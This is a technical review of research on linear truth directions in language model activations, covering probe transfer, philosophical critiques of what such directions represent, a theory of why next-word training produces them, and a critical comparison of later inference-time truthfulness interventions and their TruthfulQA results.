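Azizian and colleagues report that mixing tasks does not make probes transfer, while Ying and colleagues report that it recovers a general direction. The two studies disagree much less than their titles suggest.

| | Azizian and colleagues | Ying and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the label means | The model's own answer is correct | Mostly, a supplied statement is true |
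| Range of tasks | Factual questions, biology, mathematics | Five types of truth, several kinds of lying |
| Main model | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama-3.3-70B |
| Activations | Final tokens, last layer or three quarters of the way up | Average over the reply, a middle layer |
| Joint training with the test task included | Slightly worse than a probe for that task | About as good as the best single probe |
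| Training without the test task | Much worse | Good among the types of truth, poor on sycophancy |

Most of the conflict comes from comparing the last row of one study with the row above it in the other. Both groups get good results when the training data include the test task, and both find some failures when they don't.

A probe's success on a task included in its training is also weak evidence for a shared direction. Suppose seven tasks each had their own truth direction, at right angles to the others, with true and false examples at +1 and −1 along it and a standard deviation of 0.3 along all seven directions. The sum of the seven directions would have an AUROC of 0.96 on every task, only slightly below the nearly perfect score of a probe for that task alone. The sum of any six would have an AUROC of 0.5 on the seventh task. The Apple results show a less clear-cut version of this pattern,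 since adding up the seven separate probes worked about as well as training on all the tasks together.

The repeated erasure by Ying and colleagues partly rules this out. In the example, deleting the sum leaves no second general direction, because the remainders of the seven directions add up to zero, so no probe can score true above false in every task. Ying and colleagues found five general directions in a row. But they also found four specific directions in each domain, which is enough to build several such sums. Better evidence of sharing is that a probe trained on one type of truth works on the others, and that Liu and colleagues got about 70% on types of task absent from the training data.

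The remaining difference is that tasks transfer well within one study's main group and badly across most of the other's. The labels seem to be the most likely reason. To detect its own mistake in a word problem, a model would have to pick up an error in the calculation, whereas a wrong answer in biology may come from a missing fact. There is no obvious reason for these two kinds of error to produce the same pattern in its activations. Model size could also matter, though the statement data showed a similar pattern in an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The late layers are a weaker explanation, since Poulis and colleagues found excellent transfer from simple sums to cities at a similar depth. A direct test would give one model both supplied statements and its own answers on the same facts, and leave out one task at a time at every layer.

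## What the direction may stand for, and why training produces one

A direction that separates true statements from false ones might still represent something other than truth, such as whether most people believe the statement. Marks and Tegmark concede that they can't tell these two apart with uncontroversial statements, although their controls count against mere probability. The main rivals that remain are these:

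| What the direction may represent | Where it would differ from truth |
|---|---|
| What most people believe | Popular misconceptions |
| What educated people or scientists accept | Errors that experts share |
| What fits the context | Statements that hold only in a story or given a premise |
| What the speaker believes | Sincere falsehoods from a speaker the model is imitating |

TruthfulQA separates truth from popular belief, but its true answers also tend to sound more careful. A cleaner test would take a direction found using statements about cities and apply it to misconceptions written in the same plain style. Researchers can't run such a test on errors that experts share, because they would need to know which accepted claims are wrong.

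### What labels cannot settle

In a 2024 paper in *Philosophical Studies*, Levinstein and Herrmann argue that this problem affects any probe trained on labels. Researchers need sentences that they can label with confidence and that the model could plausibly know about. This excludes "France is hexagonal", "We are morally responsible for our choices" and most predictions about the economy. Nearly everyone agrees on whether the remaining sentences are true, so truth coincides with many other properties. Levinstein and Herrmann list eleven, including "true and easily verified online", "true or asserted in textbooks" and "believed by person X".

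They compare this to an image classifier trained on pictures of cows only on grass and camels only on sand, which learns to recognise the ground instead of the animal. The remedy there is to add pictures of cows on sand. The corresponding remedy for truth would be to add sentences on which truth and common belief differ, but many of those are contested, and the researchers' own labels for them might be wrong. If a dataset labels a popular error "true", a probe for popular belief will score higher than a probe for truth.

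The argument shows that a direction's accuracy isn't enough to determine what it represents. It doesn't show that the direction represents something other than truth, and the eleven alternatives aren't equally plausible. A model has no obvious reason to represent "true or ambiguous" as a single feature. "Commonly believed" is more plausible, because representing it would help a model predict what people write.

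Levinstein and Herrmann also suggest a kind of data that avoids part of the problem. The prompt describes an urn with six yellow balls and four purple ones, from which someone draws a ball at random. The statement "The ball drawn is purple" gets the label 0.4. Since nobody has an opinion about an invented urn, a probe that predicts these labels well can't be detecting popular belief, though it could still be detecting what follows from the context.

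### Consistency does not single out truth

Contrast-consistent search uses pairs of statements with opposite truth values and needs no labels, so one could train it on contested sentences too. Levinstein and Herrmann object that other properties also satisfy this kind of consistency rule. For any property P, the probability that a sentence is true and has P and the probability that it is false or lacks P sum to 1.

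That identity doesn't quite fit the method, which compares a sentence with its negation rather than with "false or lacking P". "Believed by most people" is a better example. When most people have a settled view, they believe either the sentence or its negation, so a probe for popular belief would give the sentence and its negation scores that add up to 1.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that arbitrary features satisfy the method's consistency structure. Any yes–no feature of a question can serve as an example, such as whether it mentions a city. Suppose a probe scores the "Yes" text 1 and the "No" text 0 if the question mentions a city, and does the reverse if it doesn't. The two scores always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero even though the probe has learned nothing about the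 answer.

A linear probe can produce these scores only if the activations contain the exclusive or (XOR) of the feature and the answer word. Rohin Shah, a researcher on this paper, suggested to Marks that models represent many such combinations.

Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments in which unsupervised methods produced classifiers for a prominent feature other than knowledge. They conclude that these methods find whatever feature is most prominent, the objection to contrast-consistent search that other researchers later took up. Their conclusion also fits the earlier probes that had only learned to detect "not". The mass-mean direction avoids this problem because labels determine the feature, but that feature may be anything that coincides with the labels.

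### In which context, and according to whom?

A model that predicts text by many authors may need to represent what each of them believes. To continue an essay by someone who thinks the Earth is flat, it helps to represent "The Earth is flat" as true for that writer. The writer's beliefs can be as consistent as anyone else's, so a consistency test won't exclude them. Farquhar and colleagues expect future unsupervised methods to have the same difficulty distinguishing a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

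Some results suggest that the direction depends on context. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on other kinds of truth also worked on statements about fiction, such as the one about Frodo carrying the One Ring. That statement should not score as true on a direction for literal truth, since Frodo never existed. It could be literally true if it is short for "In the novel, Frodo carried the One Ring", but then its meaning depends on context.

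Schouten and colleagues tested the effect of context more directly by putting supporting and contradicting sentences, some of them negated, in front of a hypothesis and counting the inconsistencies in the probes' outputs. They also shifted the premises' representations along a truth direction, which shifted those of the hypotheses too. Even if a probe's output depends on the premise, the direction may still represent what the model believes, because people also change their minds in response to what they read. Levinstein and Herrmann regard learning from a prompt as a legitimate way for a model to update a belief, even though the change is temporary.

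The shifts caused by irrelevant sentences are harder to reconcile with any of the readings. An unrelated sentence doesn't change the facts, what most people believe, or what follows from the premise. It may suggest something about the speaker, such as unreliability. Otherwise, the probe has presumably picked up some additional feature.

### When the probe and the answer disagree

Levinstein and Herrmann use an example to show that a probe can extract the right answer from a model that doesn't itself treat that answer as right. If an uncle's share price forecasts are always wrong, you can make accurate ones by reversing them. But your forecasts aren't his beliefs, since he buys shares according to his own predictions.

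The philosopher Jacqueline Harding gives three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. The uncle's reversed forecasts fail the second condition. A probe's accuracy is evidence only about the first.

This affects how to interpret a model that gives a wrong answer while a probe indicates the right one. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Kevin Liu, Stephen Casper, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jacob Andreas, 2023) studies such disagreements. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) cites it for the finding that a model's predictions sometimes disagree with its internal encoding of truth. Such disagreements can arise without deception, because researchers fit the probe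 to labels for truth, while training fits the model's output to what people write, and the two differ for any popular misconception.

A probe's score may not match the model's confidence. In contrast-consistent search, the confidence loss pushes scores towards 0 and 1 even if the model is unsure. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that such a probe can at best show which statements a model accepts, not how strongly it accepts them.

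### Four standards for a belief

In a later paper the same two philosophers proposed standards for calling an internal representation a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, name four, all of which a representation can satisfy to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the beliefs one reads off are mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer.
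- Coherence: they are consistent with each other, including across negation, "and", "or" and paraphrase.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading them works in every domain.
- Use: the model relies on them, as one would on a belief, to decide what to write.

The first standard resembles a principle from the philosophy of interpretation. To understand a speaker of an unknown language, we first assume they are right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. We need that assumption before we can identify their mistakes. Similarly, researchers would first find a representation that matches the correct answers to easy questions, then use it to look for the model's false beliefs.

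Herrmann and Levinstein saw the different truth axes of the city statements and their negations as weak evidence against uniformity. Bürger and colleagues' general direction, which works for both polarities, has since weakened this evidence, though the poor transfer to counting tasks is still evidence against uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein count a direction that reverses sign between subjects as two representations. A representation may move between layers, however, and still count as uniform if researchers have a rule for where to look. The rule could be, for example, that sentences with "and" always require a later layer.

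Use is the hardest standard to test, because a model can use a true belief to deceive as well as to inform. If shifting a model's activations changes its answer from TRUE to FALSE in a labelling task, that is some evidence of use. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate a broader test, in which researchers would push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and then ask the model what to take on a rainy day. If the model no longer recommended an umbrella, this would suggest that it also relies on the representation in ordinary reasoning.

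The four standards don't separate truth from popular belief. If a model relied on popular opinion for everything, a direction for popular opinion could satisfy all four on questions where everyone agrees, such as those about umbrellas. One might then say that the model's beliefs are simply the popular ones. To test this, researchers would have to examine questions on which the model has good evidence against the popular view.

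### Why predicting text could produce a truth signal

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a system trained only to predict the next word might still track truth, because doing so could help it predict text. They think that critics who rule this out confuse a goal with the means of reaching it. An investor, for example, may care only about profit and still need accurate beliefs about companies. Whether tracking truth does help a model predict text is an empirical question.

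Ravfogel and colleagues, at New York University and the Flatiron Institute, propose that tracking truth could help a model predict text because of what they call the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. In ordinary text, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. For example, the claim that the Earth is flat is more likely to appear after a claim that the moon landing was a hoax than in other texts. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore better predict the second.

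They looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles whose event mentions are labeled for factuality. About 2.1% of the mentions with a definite label were "certain-false". Two mentions from the same article were both certain-false about twice as often as they would have been if the labels were independent (0.09% of pairs against 0.044%). However, such labels usually record whether the text presents an event as having happened, so a certain-false mention may be an event that the article correctly denies. The figures are therefore only weak evidence that false claims cluster.

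#### The saving from one remembered bit

To study the idea without differences in style or topic, the researchers invented a language in which every text has four tokens: x y x′ y′. The tokens x and x′ are subjects, such as "the capital of France", and y and y′ are attributes, such as "Paris". Each subject has one correct attribute, g(x). With probability ρ, both attributes in a text are correct, and otherwise both are random.

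Suppose that ρ is 0.8 and that there are very many attributes. A model that ignores the first pair should give the correct second attribute a probability of about 80%. A model that checks the first pair can do better. If y is correct, it can be almost certain that y′ will be too, and if y is wrong, it can spread its probability over all the attributes. With unlimited attributes, the average saving per prediction of y′ is

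H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This saving is the entropy, in bits, of whether the text is true or false. It is largest at ρ = 0.5, where it is 1 bit, and falls to 0.72 bits at ρ = 0.8 and 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99. So even when falsehoods are rare, the model predicts slightly better by tracking them.

#### How one layer can check a fact

Ravfogel and colleagues analysed a transformer with one layer, whose attention simply averages over the tokens so far. Training gives it a memory that works in both directions. The subject token adds the attribute that belongs to it and subtracts itself, while the attribute token adds the subject that belongs to it and subtracts itself. If all these contributions have strength 1, their sum is

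ζ = −x + g(x) + g⁻¹(y) − y

where g⁻¹(y) is the subject that goes with y, and each symbol stands for a vector of length 1 at right angles to the others. After "capital of France, Paris", everything cancels and ζ is zero. After "capital of France, Rome", four different vectors remain: minus France, plus Paris, plus Italy, minus Rome. Their sum has length 2. The model has compared the attribute it remembers with the one it reads, and a mismatch gives a longer vector.

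At this stage, the vectors for true and false pairs differ in length, but the researchers prove that no linear probe can separate them. The vectors for false pairs point in many different directions, depending on the subject and attribute. The next step, normalization, divides the whole vector by its length. Suppose the vector also contains a fixed component of length 1, such as a marker for the token's position. After normalization, this component still has length 1 for a true pair but shrinks to 1/√5, or about 0.45, for a false pair. A linear probe can then separate true pairs from false ones using that component alone.

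The normalization that makes truth readable by a linear probe also adjusts the model's confidence. When ζ is short, division leaves the model's prediction for y′ relatively large, so the model becomes more confident in the attribute it has memorized. When ζ is long, the prediction shrinks and the probabilities become flatter.

#### First memory, then truth

In the main experiment, the researchers trained a one-layer transformer, including its attention, on 512 subjects and 512 attributes with ρ = 0.99. Within about 1,000 batches, the model had memorised the correct attributes and predicted them with near certainty, even after a false first pair. A linear signal for truth appeared only after about 7,500 batches (roughly a million examples). At about the same time, the model became less confident in the memorised attribute after false pairs.

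The order makes sense, because the model can't recognise a wrong attribute before it has learned the right one. Rarer falsehoods delayed the second phase. The signal still emerged at ρ = 0.999, but not when the text contained no falsehoods at all. (It does emerge without falsehoods in the simplified model with fixed attention. With trainable attention, a model that sees only true pairs learns to ignore the first one.)

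The researchers then trained small transformers with two, five or nine layers on pairs of English sentences from CounterFact, a collection of factual statements. The sentences in each pair were either both true or both false. Training went through the same two phases. But each model learned about only one relation, such as where people work, and the researchers left transfer between relations to future work. The experiments therefore explain how a signal can arise for one kind of fact, but not yet why a direction found on number comparisons works on Spanish vocabulary.

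#### The check in Llama

Pretrained models have many more layers and learn from real text, so Ravfogel and colleagues don't expect them to use exactly this mechanism. They tested two of the mechanism's predictions in Llama-3-8B, using 128 sets of statements about the languages people speak. The probability the model gave to the correct language in the next statement was about 4.6 times lower after two false statements than after true ones. This drop would be expected if falsehoods predict more falsehoods, but the model could also be imitating a pattern in the prompt, without any general feature for truth.

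The second test makes that explanation somewhat less likely. The researchers added three times the mean difference between true and false statements to all the activations in layer 11, which tended to raise the probability of the correct language, even after false statements. So the direction seems to somewhat affect how far the model goes along with a misleading context, though, as with the earlier interventions, the model may not normally rely on it.

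#### Which readings this favours

In the invented language, "true" means only that the attribute is the one most often found with its subject in the training data. The mechanism compares a statement with what the model has memorised, so it would mark an error as true if the error were common enough in the training text. This supports reading the direction as "widely asserted" rather than "true" in the strict sense. The two rarely differ for statements about capitals and translations, but they often do for misconceptions.

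The hypothesis also supports the reading that the direction is about the speaker or the text, since the signal is useful to the model for predicting whether the next statement will be reliable. In the invented texts, a false first statement always comes with a random second attribute, so "this statement is false" and "this source is unreliable" are almost the same. Texts in which an unreliable speaker sometimes says something true would separate the two, because at a true statement a signal for truth would indicate "true" while a signal for the source would still indicate "unreliable".

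The idea that the direction captures only a careful style has less support, because a linear signal emerges even with the invented language, which has no style and uses the same words in its true and false texts. Real models may learn both truth and style, since careful authors tend to make fewer mistakes.

The mechanism does not account for negation. For "The city of Paris is not in Spain", comparing Paris with Spain would produce a mismatch even though the sentence is true. The mechanism would therefore behave like the direction t_P in early layers, which reflects whether the sentence would be true without its "not". The training incentive still covers negated sentences, because a reliable author's negated sentences are also mostly true. A model that applied the "not" correctly would make better predictions, but it would need an extra step.

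### A sentence about its own score

Abel Jansma argues in *Truth is not a direction* that no probe can capture truth exactly, an objection that would apply however a model was trained. Jansma's example is the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." If the probe labels this sentence false, the sentence is true, because it describes its own score correctly. If the probe labels it true, the sentence is false, so the probe is wrong either way. The argument adapts Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive language can't contain its own complete definition of truth, and it applies to nonlinear probes too.

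Jansma tried this on Qwen3.5-4B with a small mean-difference probe. The probe was trained on 120 sentences and was 94% accurate on 36 others. Its scores for paradoxical sentences were scattered, but it correctly scored "This sentence is written in English", so self-reference alone doesn't make a sentence a problem for the probe.

Scores between 0 and 1 help only partly with self-referential sentences. If "This sentence is not true" has a score of v, it should also have a score of 1 − v, so v must be 0.5. "This sentence has a truth score less than 0.5" has no consistent score, because it jumps from true to false when its score reaches 0.5.

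The proof applies to little beyond such cases, because it needs a sentence whose truth depends, directly or indirectly, on the probe's verdict on that sentence. For an indirect case, let A be "The probe labels B false" and B be "A is true". The probe must then be wrong about B, even though B mentions neither itself nor the probe. Whether Chicago is in Canada doesn't depend on any probe, so the proof doesn't rule out a probe that is right about all ordinary facts. The proof also applies to a person asked whether "You will answer no" is true. Jansma accepts that probes can still be useful, and points out that mathematicians have managed well enough despite similar limits.

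A probe can also avoid the mistake by outputting "neither". Jansma's sentence is then false, but the probe hasn't classified it as true. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* introduces probes that can output "true", "false" or "neither" for a more practical reason, which is that some statements are neither true nor false as far as a model's knowledge goes. Its tests on 16 models indicate that the models don't encode truth and falsehood symmetrically. This asymmetry is a bigger problem for a single truth direction than Jansma's sentence is, because it concerns ordinary statements.

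## Later versions of the intervention and tests of what it changes

Li and colleagues chose many details of inference-time intervention (ITI) by trial and error, including which heads to shift, in which direction and how far. From late 2023, other groups changed these details, and most reported higher scores on TruthfulQA. The higher scores are hard to interpret because a steered model could score better by recalling the right fact more often, by declining to answer, or by giving answers that no longer sound like a popular misconception.

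### Reading an answer before it ends

ITI takes its directions from the last token of finished answers but applies them while the model is still writing. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Truth Forest*, tried to remove this mismatch with a step they call Random Peek. They cut off each reference answer at a random token and recorded the attention heads' outputs there, keeping the label of the full answer. With Random Peek, only about 40% of the 48 heads with the most accurate probes were the same as when they used the last token.

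Their other change was to use several directions per head. Li and colleagues had found that a second probe at right angles to the first still beat chance, so Chen and colleagues trained a series of probes in each head and added a penalty for any overlap between them. They then combined the probes' directions with rapidly falling weights:

Θ = e⁻¹θ₁ + e⁻²θ₂ + e⁻³θ₃ + …

With three probes, θ₁ gets about two thirds of the total weight. The true×informative scores on LLaMA-7B were:

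- 29.6 without intervention
- 34.1 with ITI along the probes' weights
- 42.1 with ITI along the mass-mean directions
- 50.2 with Random Peek and several probe directions
- 63.2 with Random Peek and a single mass-mean direction per head

Random Peek accounts for most of the improvement. Used alone, it scored 49.7, half a point less than when combined with the extra directions, which scored 36.7 on their own. The best version has no extra directions and is essentially ITI with the averages taken at random points in the answers. It also changes the model's predictions more, with a KL divergence of 0.36 on ordinary text, compared with 0.05 for the version with several directions.

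### Choosing heads with a nonlinear probe

In *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention*, Hoscilowicz, Wiacek and colleagues (2024) changed how ITI chooses its heads by replacing the linear probe with a small neural network with one hidden layer. Larger networks did worse, probably because TruthfulQA has too few examples to train them. They also averaged activations over the last four tokens of an answer when training the probes, and over the last six when computing the directions.

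The nonlinear probe only ranks the heads, and the shift is still a fixed vector. In principle, if a head's activations for true answers lay on both sides of those for false ones, a nonlinear probe could separate them well, but the difference between the two averages would be close to zero and adding it would have little effect.

In practice the combination worked well on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice track, the only one they used, and it improved both of that track's measures. With worked examples in the prompt, Llama-2-7B-chat ranked the right answer first for 33.5% of the questions without intervention, 36.4% with ITI and 50.2% with their version. With the averaging but a linear probe it scored 43.0%, and with the nonlinear probe but no averaging 40.8%. So here too, much of the gain comes from looking beyond the last token. (The abstract claims a relative improvement over ITI of "over 16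 %", but these figures give 38%. The 16 seems to be the difference in percentage points from the model without intervention.)

### Letting the strength vary

ITI applies the same strength α to every question. Fatahi Bayat, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhanced Language Model Truthfulness with Learnable Intervention and Uncertainty Expression*, show examples in which Llama-2-7B-chat reaches the right answer at different strengths for different questions. For "What flag is red and has a gold star?" no strength worked. Their method, LITO, therefore tries several:

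1. The model answers the question five times, with α set to 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25.
2. For each answer, LITO averages the last layer's activations over the answer's tokens.
3. A small recurrent network, which processes the five averages in order, estimates the probability that each answer is correct.
4. Among the answers it rates above 0.5, LITO returns the one the model gave the highest probability. If there are none, it returns "I have no comment."

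This takes five times as long as running the model once.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Activation Steering*, adjust the strength inside the model instead. A probe reads the head's current activation a, and the method adds

α (1 − p(a) + β) v

where p(a) is the probe's estimate that the activation belongs to a true answer, v is the steering direction, and α and β are constants. With invented values of α = 12 and β = 0.1, a head at p = 0.9 gets a shift of 2.4 and a head at p = 0.2 gets 10.8. The method thus mostly leaves alone the activations that already look truthful.

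Wang and colleagues also use several directions. For each question, they subtract the average activation of the false answers from that of the true ones, sort these differences into clusters, and train a separate set of probes on each cluster. They then apply the shifts from all the clusters at once, each scaled by its own probe. On LLaMA-7B, the true×informative score was 23.1 without intervention, 29.9 with ITI and 42.3 with their method, adaptive steering. Adaptive steering also changed the model's predictions on ordinary text less than ITI did, with a KL divergence of 0.24 against 0.79.

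### A different correction for each question

Some methods drop the fixed vector. According to Wang and colleagues, TruthX uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it. The autoencoder maps a model's activations into one space for meaning and another for truthfulness, and TruthX edits only the latter. This is meant to change whether an answer is true without changing what it is about. TruthX requires more training than ITI and is not confined to a few attention heads. *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning* (2024) applied TruthX to Llama-2-7B with the settings recommended by TruthX's developers, which edit ten layers.

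Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *TruthFlow*, predict a separate correction vector for each question. During training, they record the activation h at the last token of the question. They also compute d, the average activation over a correct answer's tokens minus the average over an incorrect answer's tokens. A neural network then learns to carry points from h to d along the straight line

z(t) = (1 − t)h + td

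where t runs from 0 to 1. For a new question, TruthFlow starts from h, follows the learned motion to t = 1 and takes the end point as the correction. It keeps only the part of this vector that lies along the main directions of the training corrections, then adds a multiple of it at every token in one layer.

The argument for this added complexity is that no single vector suits every question. In a two-dimensional plot of activations from Llama-2-7B-chat, the researchers drew an arrow for each question from the incorrect answer to the correct one. Only some of the arrows followed the general trend.

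The plot is weak evidence, though, because the difference between two answers also reflects their topic words, length and phrasing. TruthFlow needs its clean-up step for the same reason. Suppose every question had the same truth component, of length 1, and the other differences between the answers added random variation with a standard deviation of 2 along the same axis. About 31% of the arrows would then point against the trend, even though one vector would be the right correction for every question. Better evidence for TruthFlow is that it reports higher scores than earlier interventions on hallucination benchmarks, but a more flexible method could also score higher by picking up more of the benchmark's style.

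### Why the reported gains are hard to compare

The table lists the results that can be compared with an ITI score for the same model and metric. LITO's metric, the TA score, is the geometric mean of the percentage of answers that are correct and the percentage that are either correct or refusals.

| Method | Model and metric | No intervention | ITI | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Peek, several directions | LLaMA-7B, true×informative | 29.6 | 42.1 | 50.2 |
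| Random Peek, mass-mean | LLaMA-7B, true×informative | 29.6 | 42.1 | 63.2 |
| Adaptive steering | LLaMA-7B, true×informative | 23.1 | 29.9 | 42.3 |
| Nonlinear probe | Llama-2-7B-chat, multiple choice | 33.5 | 36.4 | 50.2 |
| LITO | Llama-2-7B-chat, TA on TruthfulQA | 45.1 | 49.9 | 49.6 |
| LITO | Llama-2-7B-chat, TA on Natural Questions | 29.2 | 31.7 | 38.8 |

Comparing scores across rows is unreliable. ITI on LLaMA-7B scores 42.1 in *Truth Forest* and 29.9 in *Adaptive Activation Steering*, although Zhongzhi Chen and Xianfeng Jiao co-wrote both papers. Adaptive steering's score of 42.3 is the same as the one the Harvard group had reported for ITI. Starting scores also differ for other models. Chen and colleagues report a final score of 70.5 for Alpaca, compared with 65.1 in the Harvard paper, but their Alpaca started 8 points higher, so the gain was slightly smaller.

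The headline improvements in *Adaptive Activation Steering* are hard to compare because they appear to use different metrics. The 142% improvement for LLaMA is the relative rise in the truth score, from 24.0% to 58.0%. The 34% for LLaMA 3 matches the relative rise in the true×informative score, from 31.2 to 41.7. The paper gives no ITI result for LLaMA 3. At least one number in its main results is wrong, because one comparison method has a true×informative score of 31.6 and a truth score of 29.0, and a product of two percentages can't exceed either of them.

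#### Prompts with examples

Few-shot prompting, which gives the model a few good examples, remains a strong alternative to these methods. In experiments by Chen and colleagues where the methods could use only a small part of TruthfulQA, few-shot prompting scored 45.9 and Truth Forest alone 41.5. In the adaptive-steering experiments, prompting scored 39.5 and adaptive steering alone 39.1.

The newer methods add more to few-shot prompting than ITI does. Truth Forest raised the few-shot score by 11.6 points and adaptive steering raised it by 7.1, whereas ITI raised it by 2.3 points in one set of experiments and not at all in the other. This weakens the suspicion that every such intervention only duplicates the effect of a prompt containing careful answers.

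#### Different judges

Scores for open-ended answers also depend on who grades them. In a blind test, Li and colleagues had people grade LLaMA-7B's answers with and without ITI. They found that the fine-tuned GPT-3 judges slightly overestimated truthfulness and underestimated informativeness, but did not favour either version. This partly addresses the worry that the judges might reward a cautious style, though only for one model.

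Later papers judged answers differently. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether each answer to a TruthfulQA question meant the same as the reference answer. Hoscilowicz and colleagues avoided open-ended answers, partly because the scores could change if OpenAI updated GPT-4.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, tested several ways of marking on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. They measured agreement with the true marks on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. DeepSeek-V3, a very large model, reached 0.72 when it judged answers without a reference answer and 0.98 when it had one. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 with the reference. Multiple choice reached 0.26, mostly because models picked the right option for problems they could not solve without seeing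 the options. These results support the kind of comparison Fatahi Bayat and colleagues made, but TruthfulQA answers are harder to mark than mathematics answers because a true answer can take many forms.

### More true answers or fewer answers

As with the original ITI results, part of a higher truth score may come from the model declining to answer more often. The table gives the same estimates for the later experiments, again assuming that all uninformative answers are true. Figures are percentages.

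| Model and method | True | Informative | Both (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B in *Truth Forest* | 30.6 | 97 | 27 |
| with ITI | 45.4 | 93 | 38 |
| with Random Peek and mass-mean | 77.2 | 82 | 59 |
| LLaMA-7B in *Adaptive Activation Steering* | 24.0 | 96 | 20 |
| with ITI | 38.1 | 78 | 17 |
| with adaptive steering | 58.0 | 73 | 31 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat in *Adaptive Activation Steering* | 61.8 | 79 | 40 |
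| with adaptive steering | 73.3 | 89 | 63 |

In the adaptive-steering experiments, ITI raised LLaMA-7B's truth score by 14 points, but uninformative answers rose by 18, so refusals and other empty answers could explain the whole gain. Adaptive steering raised the truth score by 34 points and uninformative answers by 23, so empty answers could not explain about 11 points of the gain. Random Peek with mass-mean directions did much better by this estimate, gaining 47 points in truth and losing 15 in informativeness.

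However, adaptive steering made Llama-2-7B-chat more informative as well as more truthful, so refusals can't explain that improvement. This may be because the chat model already declined or hedged a lot, and steering made some of those answers more definite.

LITO's goal includes refusals, which are reasonable when a model doesn't know the answer. But refusals can raise its TA score substantially without any new correct answers. A model that answers 30% of questions correctly and the rest wrongly has a TA score of 30. If it declines to answer half of the questions it would have got wrong, 65% of its replies are correct or refusals, and the score rises to √(65 × 30) ≈ 44. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues acknowledge that LITO gives up some correct answers for more truthfulness.

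They also tested a much simpler rule. It takes the most confident of the five answers and declines if the confidence is below 0.6. Over three chat models and four datasets, this rule raised the TA score by an average of 2.1 points over the original models, compared with 3.6 for LITO. More than half of LITO's gain is therefore available from the model's output probabilities, without a network that reads its activations. (The five candidate answers still come from ITI.)

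### Do steered models recall more facts?

Refusals earn nothing on questions with fixed answers, so these are a better test of recall. In the original experiments, ITI improved LLaMA-7B on three such benchmarks by 1.5 to 4.7 points. Tests on later models found less:

| Test of Llama-2-7B-chat (% correct) | No intervention | ITI | Nonlinear version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 41.2 | 40.3 | 44.3 |
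| MMLU | 38.5 | 38.6 | 40.3 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 27.3 | 30.5 | 33.9 |

Hoscilowicz and colleagues ran these three tests, and ITI helped on only one. Their own version helped on all three, by 1.8 to 6.6 points, much less than its 17-point gain on TruthfulQA. The KL divergence on ordinary text differs from row to row in their results, which suggests that they used a different strength or number of heads for each benchmark. The Harvard group kept its settings fixed, which is a stricter test.

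LITO's experiments also tested ITI alone, with directions computed from each dataset's own examples. The researchers reported results for whichever of the five strengths scored best on the test questions, which makes ITI look better than it would with a strength chosen in advance. Even so, ITI raised the TA score of the three chat models by only 0.8 points on average, and it lowered Vicuna's score on TruthfulQA from 43.1 to 41.5. The average gain was larger for two older GPT-2 models, at about 5 points. The prompts contained five worked examples and an instruction to decline when unsure, so the small effect on the chat models fits the earlier finding that ITI adds little to a good prompt.

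Multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA with LLaMA-7B is consistent with this. Adaptive steering reached 28.8% and ITI 28.7%, although their true×informative scores differed by 12 points. The model wrote quite different answers under the two methods but ranked the fixed answer choices almost equally well. The main exception is the large multiple-choice gain from the nonlinear version, which would be worth repeating on questions less closely related to those used to find the directions.

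*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tested a related kind of steering rather than ITI itself, and also found modest effects. So the evidence that steering helps models recall facts they would otherwise get wrong is much weaker than the gains on TruthfulQA suggest.

Making a model less truthful is easier than making it more truthful, because a model doesn't need to contain the correct information to give a wrong answer. *Adversarial Representation Engineering* (2024) describes an editing method that reduced false answers on TruthfulQA more than ITI did. The same method, used in reverse, made the model give very few correct answers.

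### Cues in the benchmark's answers

The last possible effect, a change of style, is the hardest to measure, because the true and false answers in TruthfulQA also differ in style. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that one can often pick the right multiple-choice option without seeing the question, using two tricks. If two options mean the same thing, such as "you get bad luck" and "you have misfortune", neither can be the only right answer. And when several wrong options are variations on one misconception, the right answer is the odd one out. Together the tricks could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy. A program that used a language model to apply them answered about two thirds of the questions correctly.

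These tricks don't directly explain ITI's multiple-choice scores, because they work only when a model is given all the options at once. The Harvard group scored each answer separately.

Two of the benchmark's creators replied with a new version. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) pair one correct answer with one incorrect answer. They chose the incorrect answers by hand to express the misconception and, where possible, to match the correct answer in format and length. Nearly all the models they tested did better with two options than with the original four or more. From this they argue that the extra options gave the models no useful clues and that past results are probably valid.

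This argument has a gap. Guessing gets 50% right with two options and perhaps 20% with five, so a model could benefit from the odd-one-out trick on the old version and still score higher on the new one. Their other comparison, that models performed similarly on both versions, is more reassuring.

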